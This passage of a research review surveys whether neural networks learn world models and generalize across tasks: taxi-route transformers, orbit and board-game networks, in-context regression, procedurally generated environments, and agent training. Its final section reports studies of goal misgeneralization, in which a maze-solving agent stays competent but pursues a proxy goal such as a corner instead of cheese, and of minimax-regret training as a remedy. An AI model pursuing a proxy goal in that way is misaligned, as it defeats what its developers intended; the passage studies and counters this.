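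By the usual measures, all three models did very well. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible, even though those pairs of origin and destination were not in its training data. The other tests gave very different results. In the detour columns, a random legal turn replaced the model's choice with the stated probability at each move.

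| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression score | Share of distinguishing continuations recognized | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk model's advantage is unlikely to come from having the most data. The model trained on noisy shortest paths had ten times as many routes as the one trained on exact shortest paths, and a much larger network, but did not clearly improve on it.

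The shortest-path training routes contained no forced detours or wrong turns, so the model had no practice in recovering from them. After a detour, the taxi is still at an ordinary intersection with an ordinary destination, and the training data may well include routes that start at that intersection, so only the taxi's earlier path is unfamiliar. A model that tracked the taxi's location and destination and ignored how it got there would continue as usual.

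Ordinary training does not force a transformer to compress the past into a summary. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer can look up any earlier item in the sequence instead. Wentworth's theorem assumes that the past must be compressed, and that assumption fails here even when the routes are varied.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They sampled 6,400 pairs of intersections, had the model generate a route for each, and added a false street only where a route made no sense on the real map. The reconstructed map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to valid routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very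 far from having recovered the street map.

### Is the map missing, or does the model lose its place?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this conclusion. They examined the random-walk model's activations and found a nearly complete map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. A linear formula fitted to these activations also predicted the next intersection correctly for 89% of legal moves from intersections not used in the fitting.

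The network also uses this information. In 200 test scenes, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to encode a different intersection one move from the destination. The network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position in 93% of scenes, compared with none before the edit.

They trace the illegal turns to confusion between positions. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, and on some routes the signal for the current position becomes weak. The signal for another intersection can then be stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the current position. The signal for the current position is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of states in ordinary routes but 5.4% in the map test. Training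 routes typically start 9 moves from the destination, while starts and destinations in the map test are a median of 32 moves apart. The random walks thus included detours but few distant destinations, so the training data did not meet the theorems' long-horizon assumption.

The compression test is also sensitive to the horizon. It samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single disagreement counts as failure. With 40 moves per continuation, each pair has 1,200 chances to fail, so a model that makes independent errors about once in 1,700 moves fails half the time. Beckmann and colleagues kept the pairs of routes fixed and moved the destination farther away. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the activations still encoded the right intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases.

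The comparison with random errors in the map test rules out errors scattered at random but not errors caused by losing track of position, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Weak position signals are at most part of the explanation. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3% in the map test, but success with frequent adversarial detours rose only from 63% to 72%.

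The dispute also concerns only the random-walk model. In the two shortest-path models, the same method reliably identified 13% and 17% of intersections. Both models still had a usable internal representation of the direction to the destination. This seems to be roughly what their training required, since knowing the familiar routes and the direction of the destination is enough for a taxi that never has to leave those routes.

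Changing the training objective can improve the map without new data. Teoh and colleagues train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item, and prove that if it does both perfectly, the state is a sufficient summary of the past. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues on random walks, this training raised the share of correctly predicted street connections from 82% to 95%, but raised success with detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several moves at once also improves the compression score. Adding a constraint on the internal states made routes more robust to detours, though the test forced a detour at only 1% of moves.

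All these destinations are shallow goals in the goal theorem's sense. The taxi only has to reach one intersection eventually, so each goal has depth 1 however many turns the route takes. The theorem therefore cannot explain the map inside the random-walk model.

### Orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

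The researchers developed the inductive-bias probe to find out what the network had learned. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each of many small, artificial data sets in which the correct answer depends only on the true state, then compare the copies' answers to new inputs. If the network has organized its knowledge around the state, each copy should give the same answer to two inputs that share a state, and the copies should often give different answers to inputs with different states. The network was trained only to predict the next position, and the probe in effect tests it on varied goals.

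For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 data sets whose answers were linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often treated very different states alike and similar states differently.

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. Three of the formulas did not include distance, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. A comparison model given the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

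In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed the information it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear formula to the activations of the unmodified network. In 50 sets of solar systems unlike those in training, the formula's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's estimates. The fine-tuning data contained stars of a single mass, so training on it did little to preserve information needed for other solar systems.

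A linear formula fitted to the raw positions reached a correlation of only 0.45, so the network had done much of the computation needed to predict force. A formula fitted to the activations shows that they contain information about force, but the network may still not rely on the state when it learns a new task from a few examples, which is what the inductive-bias probe tests.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the kind of model a transformer learns depends on how many past positions it receives as input. They used a simpler version of the problem, with a fixed star and exact coordinates instead of the original study's 7,000 intervals per axis. With the last 100 positions as input, the network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly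 (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

The network with the longer input predicted orbits better, so training that rewards only accuracy would favour Kepler's model over Newton's. On undisturbed orbits, nothing else distinguishes them. But suppose an outside push cuts the speed of a planet on a circular orbit by 20%. Under Newton's law, the planet moves onto an ellipse that brings it to 47% of its original distance from the star. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would at first keep predicting something close to the old circle, whereas one that computes the force from the last two would need only two positions after the push to predict the new orbit. Such a push is an intervention in the sense of the causal theorem, and the training data contained none.

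Adding variety to the data did help with a related problem, the accumulation of small errors as the network predicted further ahead. When Liu and colleagues trained on exact past positions, these errors often grew until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Adding moderate random noise to the past positions during training largely prevented this, because the network was then trained to continue from slightly wrong positions.

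### Board positions inside Othello networks

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to continue lists of moves without seeing a board. A classifier trained on the network's activations identified the contents of each square with high accuracy. Editing the activations to represent a different board also changed which moves the network predicted. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear classifier is enough if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven families of language models and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board.

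The kind of games in the training data makes a large difference. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues compared an Othello network trained on championship games with one trained on synthetic games. The two were similarly good at predicting legal moves and encoding the board, but the championship network had a compression score of 0.00 and the synthetic network 0.98. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' choices, the championship network completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the synthetic network. Once again, the weaker network had trained on data without forced detours, since experts rarely make strange moves.

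The inductive-bias probe gave less favourable results. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks on small samples of Othello boards labelled 0 or 1 at random. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the resulting board still had the correct set of legal moves.

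One would expect this grouping from a training objective that tests only the next move, but the grouping doesn't show that finer distinctions are absent. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where 91% of intersections had activations most like those of other intersections with the same legal turns. The network could still tell nearly all intersections apart. The grouping also made it more robust, because confusing two intersections with the same legal turns does not lead to an illegal turn.

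### Random and recorded games of chess

Records of skilled play leave out most legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) note in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that a network trained to predict moves from such records cannot easily distinguish an illegal move from a bad one, since both are nearly absent from the data. In a position with 30 legal moves, random play gives each a probability of 1/30, while strong players may choose among only two or three.

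Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on six collections of random, human or computer games, with four training objectives. Those trained on the largest collections chose legal moves in at least 99.75% of test cases. An adversary then played legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply, and it succeeded against every transformer in at least some games. Training on larger data sets made the transformers harder to provoke into illegal moves.

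The results appear to contradict those for Othello. With the standard objective, the strongest adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, but in fewer than 40% against the one trained on 16 million human games. One likely reason is that each network played the move to which it assigned the highest probability. A network trained on random games gives all legal moves similar probabilities, so a small error can make an illegal move the most probable. A network trained on human games usually gives most of the probability to a few strong moves.

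The network trained on human games also did better in the first test because that test started from positions in the training data. When each game began with 30 random moves per player, the adversary's success rate against it rose to 86%. Even an opponent that played at random then provoked an illegal move in about half of games, up from 11%. The human games had supplied many examples, but few contained the kind of unusual positions that random moves produce.

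Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess networks to give equal probability to every legal move, which teaches the rules more directly. Many of these networks became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data, although the rules of chess don't change at that point.

It is also unclear whether such networks use the board positions that classifiers find in them. When an adversary tried to confuse the classifier, most of the illegal moves it provoked from the network were also illegal on the board the classifier reported. For the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% were legal on that board. The activations therefore often contained enough information to reject the move the network chose. However, this classifier read only the last layer, and the network may use the board in earlier layers. In the taxi network,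 the position was clearest in layer 18 of 48. The editing experiments in Othello and taxi networks are better evidence of whether networks use these positions, because they tested how changing the internal state affected the next move.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move, including details such as castling rights, so the board did not have to be inferred from legal moves. They then tested the networks on random legal games. Every type of move in those games, defined by its starting and target squares and any promotion, also occurred in the training data, so only the combinations were new. Accuracy on human games largely levelled off at about 18 million weights. On random games of the same length, different network designs still performed differently at about 43 million weights, the largest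 size tested.

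## How many training tasks and environments are enough

The networks trained on routes, orbits and board games each learned a single set of rules. Other experiments train a system on a known number of versions of the rules or goals, then test it on new ones. They show how far success on some goals or environments in a family extends to the rest.

### Three things called diversity

Many training situations, such as new video game levels, come from a generator, a program that produces them at random. Developers can make training more diverse by drawing more samples from one generator, by adding generators with different rules, or by setting more goals within one environment. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes new tasks, which give an agent new objectives, from new environments, which change how the world responds to its actions. Each kind of diversity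 could help meet the hypothesis of a different theorem.

| What increases | Example | Relevant theorem | What the increase can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from one generator | More levels of one game | Average-case theorem (Nayebi) | Mean regret on new samples close to that on training samples |
| Generators | Games with different rules | Causal theorem (Richens and Everitt) | More of the interventions under which the agent must succeed |
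| Goals within one environment | New targets in the same maze | Goal theorem (Richens and colleagues) | More of the required goals, if they are deep enough |

More goals also help to pin down the world model of an agent that learns values, which may need only a handful.

### Learning regression from examples

In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the input, without changing the network's weights. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can do this for new tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients. The transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and their sum weighted by those coefficients, plus noise. It had to predict each sum from the eight numbers and the earlier examples.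 The team drew M tasks at random before training and trained only on those, with fresh examples every time.

Two ideal predictors serve as standards of comparison. The memorizing predictor knows the M training tasks and assumes that the current task is one of them. It gives each task a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is that task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, and then averages the tasks' coefficients. The generalizing predictor knows only that coefficients follow a bell curve around zero. It uses ridge regression, which for a single coefficient w gives the estimate

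w = Σxy/(Σx² + σ²).

Suppose there is one coefficient, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only training tasks have coefficients 1 and 3. A new task has coefficient 5, and its first example is x = 1, y = 5. The memorizing predictor estimates 3, and more examples cannot raise its estimate above 3. Ridge regression estimates 4 after one such example and about 4.9 after ten.

The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so a network that fully minimized its training loss would behave like that predictor and fail on new tasks. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network did behave this way. With more, it did better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks, but its training loss was higher than the minimum possible.

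Raventós and colleagues located the change more exactly by training on more examples without adding tasks. The extra data made the network more like the memorizing predictor when there were up to 16,384 tasks, and more like ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

Every new task here has probability zero under the training distribution, so performance on it does not affect the training objective. The network's success on new tasks must come from which solutions it learns most easily. The number of training tasks required only roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 16,000 for 8 coefficients to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, although the number needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially.

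### Generalization that disappears with more training

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that a network can learn a general method and later lose it. They trained small transformers on sequences from K ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can predict the next state by counting what has followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and recall its probabilities, which takes fewer observations but works only for the training chains.

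Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them and never learned the counting method. With more chains, the networks learned to count but switched to memorizing after enough further training. Extrapolating from how the time before memorization grows with the number of chains, Gibson and colleagues estimate that this switch no longer happens above about 7,000 chains. Beyond that point, the network seems unable to store the chains. Each chain has 90 independent probabilities, so 7,000 chains contain 630,000 numbers.

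The lower threshold depends on which method the network learns faster. Slowing the learning of the counting method roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which made memorizing easier, raised it tenfold. Neither change made the training chains less varied.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain why networks generalize before they memorize by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing many tasks is complex, so a network that favours simple solutions generalizes first. As training continues, evidence accumulates that memorizing predicts better, and this eventually outweighs the added complexity. They predict, and find in experiments, that the time until this switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives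 the same order in a model of documents generated from topics, where the period of generalization also lengthens as topics are added.

How many tasks are enough depends on the network and the length of training. A larger network can store more tasks, so it may need more of them before it generalizes. Raventós and colleagues found a higher threshold when they enlarged their small network, but widening their main network did not change the threshold.

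### How widely the tasks are spread

The number of training tasks doesn't measure how different they are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied both. Each of their regression tasks was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, given by the task's ten coefficients. They drew training tasks only from a cap around one pole and measured the cap's size by the angle from the pole to its edge, so a 180° cap is the whole sphere.

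Transformers trained on tasks from a spherical cap smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Above 120°, they did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With noisy examples, the threshold was about 135°. The number of training tasks also mattered. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them, while those trained on many tasks from a small cap generalized within that cap. They generalized to the whole sphere only when trained on many tasks from a large cap.

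In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface, even though 120° is only two thirds of the full 180°. A 135° cap covers more than 99%. Full generalization therefore required training on nearly the whole family of tasks. Networks trained on a 45° cap, which covers under 1% of the surface, still generalized partially. At the opposite pole, they did better than the best predictor that assumes every task lies in the cap.

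Kwon, Xu and colleagues prove a sharper limit for a simplified transformer in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026). The model can learn any task that is a weighted sum of training tasks, even if training never included anything like that mixture, but its error grows as tasks get further from any such sum. Suppose some training tasks use features 1 and 3 and the rest use features 2 and 3. The model can then handle tasks that use all three features, but not tasks that depend on a fourth, even with more training tasks of the same two types.

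Goddard and colleagues' results suggest that this condition isn't sufficient for ordinary transformers. Even a narrow cap contains ten tasks whose weighted sums can produce every other task, yet transformers trained on narrow caps failed on tasks outside them. Perhaps the training tasks must also vary enough in every direction for the network to pick up the variation.

The memorization threshold may be less sensitive to such details. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition from memorizing to generalizing still occurs when the training tasks have a non-uniform structure, and that it does not depend on the test tasks.

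### Game levels and open-ended worlds

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on one game at a time, using between 100 and 100,000 levels, to measure how many were needed to generalize. Agents with few training levels did much worse on new levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In a separate test, agents that always met the levels in the same order became good at the first several, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

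The number of levels needed depends on how much the generated levels vary. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), Procgen requires over 10,000 levels, while 1,000 are enough in MiniGrid, a simpler set of grid worlds.

An agent that fails one level in ten in both training and testing has no generalization gap, so closing the gap does not show that an agent is reliable. Because the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, a closed gap shows only that the agent's average performance on the training levels is close to its average over the generator. This is useful for applying Nayebi's theorem, provided the generator produces enough diagnostic goals, but it does not bound regret on rare levels.

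In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) also varied the goals. Their agents trained in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which up to three players move objects around. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to keep an opponent in view. After training on 700,000 games, the final agent earned at least some reward in 95% of held-out tasks. The team judged the remaining tasks impossible even for humans.

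Earning some reward is a weak test, since one rewarded moment in a two-minute game is enough to pass. The agent's results on tasks the researchers designed by hand are more informative. These tasks included hide and seek and capture the flag, which the agent had never played, and it earned at least 65% of the best possible total reward across the set.

XLand goals vary widely, but each describes the state of the world at one moment. They therefore have a depth of only 1 as the goal theorem defines it, like the taxi destinations.

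The original XLand also kept its rules fixed. Layouts, goals and opponents changed, but the controls, physics and terrain building blocks did not. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), from DeepMind, added rules that differ between tasks. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often could not see these rules and had to discover them by experiment. The new version has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, so even a billion of them would be less than one part in 10³⁰. The trained agent still adapted to held-out tasks about as quickly as human players.

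This second version comes closer to the causal theorem because the agent has to succeed under different rules. But the agent can experiment, which the theorem rules out. The result in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* fits better. It shows that if different rules require different actions, the agent's memory must record which rules apply.

Both XLand teams selected tasks to suit the agent's current ability, because most random tasks were too hard or too easy to learn from. Without this selection, performance in the 2021 study fell by about 65%. A further step is to let an adversary choose the environments.

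### Language-model agents in hundreds or thousands of environments

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 generators of problems such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an antiderivative. Each can produce unlimited problems, and a program checks the answers. They trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these generators, using the same training procedure, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out generators. All four models did better when trained on more generators. Since one generator already supplies unlimited data, the improvement must come from the variety of problems.

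*POSEIDON* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for agents that do scientific work. It built training environments from collections of scientific code. Drawing recorded training runs from more collections consistently improved results on four benchmarks when the number of runs, the average difficulty and the mix of task types stayed the same. Changing the difficulty had no consistent effect.

Larger efforts use automatically built environments with databases and software tools. *Agent-World* (2026) describes 1,978 of them, with 19,822 tools in total. As the number used in training rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score on parts of three outside benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after about 500. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, mentions a project with more than 45,000 coding environments. Scores in that project rose with the logarithm of the number of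 environments, so going from 5,000 to 10,000 would help only as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

Returns may also diminish because new environments repeat old ones. *EnvFactory* (2026) suggests this after finding a larger gain between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller second gain even if each environment were equally useful.

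Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that more environments can even do harm.

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents that work from images on subsets of a pool of 200 environments. Success on unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. The total amount of training was fixed, so each of the 160 environments received less than half as much as each of the 60, which may explain part of the fall. Training on one environment could also undo what an agent had learned in another, and this happened more with images than with text. Training on thirty environments chosen to cover many abilities without conflicting gave better results than training on the full pool.

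Training in a single environment can transfer unevenly to others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that most agents trained this way improved in other environments, though by much less than in their own. Some got much worse in a new environment because they failed to use its actions correctly. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) connects transfer to pretraining, when a language model first learns from large amounts of text. Transfer is strong in mathematics, code and science, which are common in that text, and minimal in abstract logic, which is rarer.

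### The case that training can cover the family

These results support an optimistic view of the theorems' hypotheses. If a network trained on enough members of a family learns a method that works for the rest, training doesn't have to include every member. In the regression experiments, the number needed grew only in proportion to the number of coefficients. Simple arithmetic allows regret in rare situations to be as high as total failure, but if networks generalize this way, that limit would be a poor guide to what trained systems do.

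Language models also start with a large advantage over the small networks in those experiments. Pretraining exposes them to descriptions of a vast range of tasks, tools and accidents, and reinforcement learning then adds practice in thousands of environments. Developers can create many more environments by combining parts. *CompoWorld* (2026) builds them from reusable services, so each training example can come from a different combination. With 100 services, there are 161,700 ways to choose three. If agents keep improving on benchmarks their developers did not build, as in *Agent-World*, it is less plausible that they have merely memorized their training environments.

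This is a good argument for expecting low average regret on new tasks that resemble the training tasks. It gives less reason to think the assumptions of the causal and goal theorems hold, because environments made in similar ways tend to share hidden regularities.

### Regularities that every environment shares

Quality control is one source of such regularities. Procgen's designers tried to make every level solvable and believe more than 99% are. *Agent-World* kept a tool only if it ran and passed more than half of its tests. XLand's generator never placed a goal on a platform without a ramp to it. When the researchers built a world by hand with no ramp to the goal, the agent first looked for a ramp and then began throwing objects around.

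Suppose that in every training environment, tools report success only when they have succeeded. An agent that trusts these reports earns at least as much reward as one that checks them, and more if checking takes time. Adding a thousand environments with accurate reports would not change this. In the terms of Bellot and colleagues, the share of training cases with a false report is zero, so we cannot tell from training behaviour alone whether the agent would trust a false report or check it. Pretraining may help, since the model has probably read about tools that fail silently, but the reward still favours acting as though they never do.

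The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents may learn surface patterns if their environments are too alike. Zhu and colleagues found overlap among their own 200 environments. With the help of a language model, they identified 72 core abilities, and 30 environments were enough to cover them all.

Tests on held-out environments often cannot reveal such regularities, because the test environments have them too. In *RLVE*, the 50 held-out generators and the training generators came from the same set of 400, which one team wrote to the same principles. A small test set can also miss rare kinds of environment. If 1% of possible environments are of an unusual kind, a random set of 256 training environments has an 8% chance of containing none, and a random set of 50 test environments has a 61% chance. The outside benchmarks used for *Agent-World*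 are a better test, though they also involve calling software tools to complete a stated task.

Greater depth is a separate difficulty. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) made familiar benchmarks harder by adding steps that depend on one another. Success rates fell in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 5 fell from 86.67% to 28.57%, about the rate expected if it had to complete nine of the original tasks in a row. Training on the harder environments improved results more than training on the originals, so developers can supply some of the missing depth. But longer chains of dependent steps don't necessarily include anything like the goal theorem's diagnostic goals.

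Developers can sometimes remove a regularity once they notice it. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) added small amounts of irrelevant information to what agents observed during training, which consistently made them more robust in other domains. One likely reason is that the original environments showed agents little except what they needed, so the agents never had to learn what to ignore.

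## Training against the worst maze with minimax regret

Developers can use a program to search for the environments in which an agent does worst, rather than adding environments at random. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies whether this prevents goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal.

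The main example is a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In nearly all training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal because it leads to the same behaviour as "go to the cheese" in most training mazes, but not when the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse that has learned the proxy goal still finds its way through new mazes, but it heads for the corner and ignores the cheese.

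If the cheese were always in the corner, the reward would not favour seeking the cheese over seeking the corner, so something else would have to determine which goal the agent learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of objects. The agents chose fairly consistently, even though training had never required such choices. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents still valued features of their first goal after further training on a second.

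### What the two theorems guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. A maze separates the goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a constant C. (Return is total reward, discounted for delay and here scaled between 0 and 1.) They call a rise in the share of separating mazes, from α in training to β in deployment, a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift.

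The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes mean return over a fixed distribution of mazes to within a tolerance ε. If α ≤ ε, some policy that meets this tolerance in training pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each separating maze, so its mean loss in training is at most α.

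Suppose α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. Pursuing the proxy then lowers the mean return in training by at most 0.001, a tenth of the tolerance. If C is 0.9 and every deployment maze separates the goals, the same policy loses more than 0.9 in deployment. Training would have to come within 0.0009 of the best mean return to exclude this policy. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

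The second theorem is about minimax regret, a training objective that minimizes the largest regret over all mazes. If a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the minimum, its mean return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any distribution over the specified set of mazes. The proof relies on the mouse seeing the whole maze, which lets one policy be optimal in every maze and makes the minimum zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore at most ε on average under any distribution.

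With ε = 0.01, this excludes the mouse that ignores the cheese, because a single separating maze gives it a regret above 0.9. The value of α makes no difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of optimal under every distribution over the mazes must be within ε of minimax regret. This follows because a distribution can put all its weight on one maze. The second theorem is close to a restatement of the worst-case condition, and the hard part is training a policy that meets it.

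A small regret bound still permits a weak preference for the corner. In the experiments, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, so cheese 20 steps away is worth about 0.981. A detour through the corner that adds ten steps lowers that value by just under 0.01. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that such bounds also cannot distinguish beneficial outcomes from harmful ones. They propose comparing an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it.

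### How the adversary chooses mazes

Unsupervised environment design is a family of training methods in which a program called the adversary keeps adapting the environments to the agent. In the regret-based version, the adversary is trained to maximize the agent's regret, and the agent is trained to minimize it. If the two reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent has a minimax-regret policy.

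Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with domain randomization, which draws every training maze from the same fixed distribution. The first method, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a collection of 4,096 mazes. In some rounds, it draws new random mazes, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest regret. In others, it trains the agent on mazes from the collection. The second method, ACCEL, also randomly edits the mazes it has just trained on, such as by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited mazes if regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could not move the cheese, so they could produce variants of existing separating mazes but could not create the first one.

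Calculating regret requires the best possible return in each maze. A shortest-path algorithm can find it in a small maze, but for most realistic tasks nobody knows the best policy. The team therefore also tested an estimate that doesn't require knowing it, which is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a maze minus its current average return there. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, the estimated regret is zero, even though the true regret may be close to 1.

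An adversary that looked only for low returns would not need to know the best possible return, but it would favour impossible mazes. When the team tried this, walls blocked off the cheese in about 80% of the collected mazes for most training distributions, compared with 18% of randomly generated corner mazes. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Regret is zero in an impossible maze, so a regret-based adversary would not favour one.

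If the adversary's mazes fall short of the maximum regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. If the adversary never produces a separating maze, η can be close to 1, and the guarantee is then empty.

### Results in three kinds of maze

The experiments used three environments on a 13-by-13 grid. The last column gives the approximate share of separating mazes that agents trained with domain randomization needed before they pursued the true goal.

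| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the third environment, ordinary mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Separating mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting more than 3 keys wastes time.

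Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested α at 0, at 1, and at values from 0.00001 to 0.1. They trained each agent for 200 million steps, or 400 million with keys and chests, and evaluated it on 256 separating mazes. With domain randomization and a low α, the agents still did well in ordinary mazes, but in separating mazes they went to the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys. They were therefore competent but had learned the wrong goal.

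The regret-based methods usually generalized correctly even when separating mazes were much rarer. With cheese in the corner, all of them did so at an α of 1%, and some did at lower values. ACCEL with the exact best return was robust in all three environments at every positive α. At the lowest positive α, the training settings imply that a run in either cheese environment drew about 1.6 million random mazes, of which only about 16 separated the goals. ACCEL could edit these few into many similar ones.

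Every other combination of method and regret estimate failed in at least some cases when separating mazes were rare enough, and at α = 0 even ACCEL with the exact best return failed. With keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Separating mazes there have few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, and the regret estimates were too low. Across 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was, some agents also failed at particular positions.

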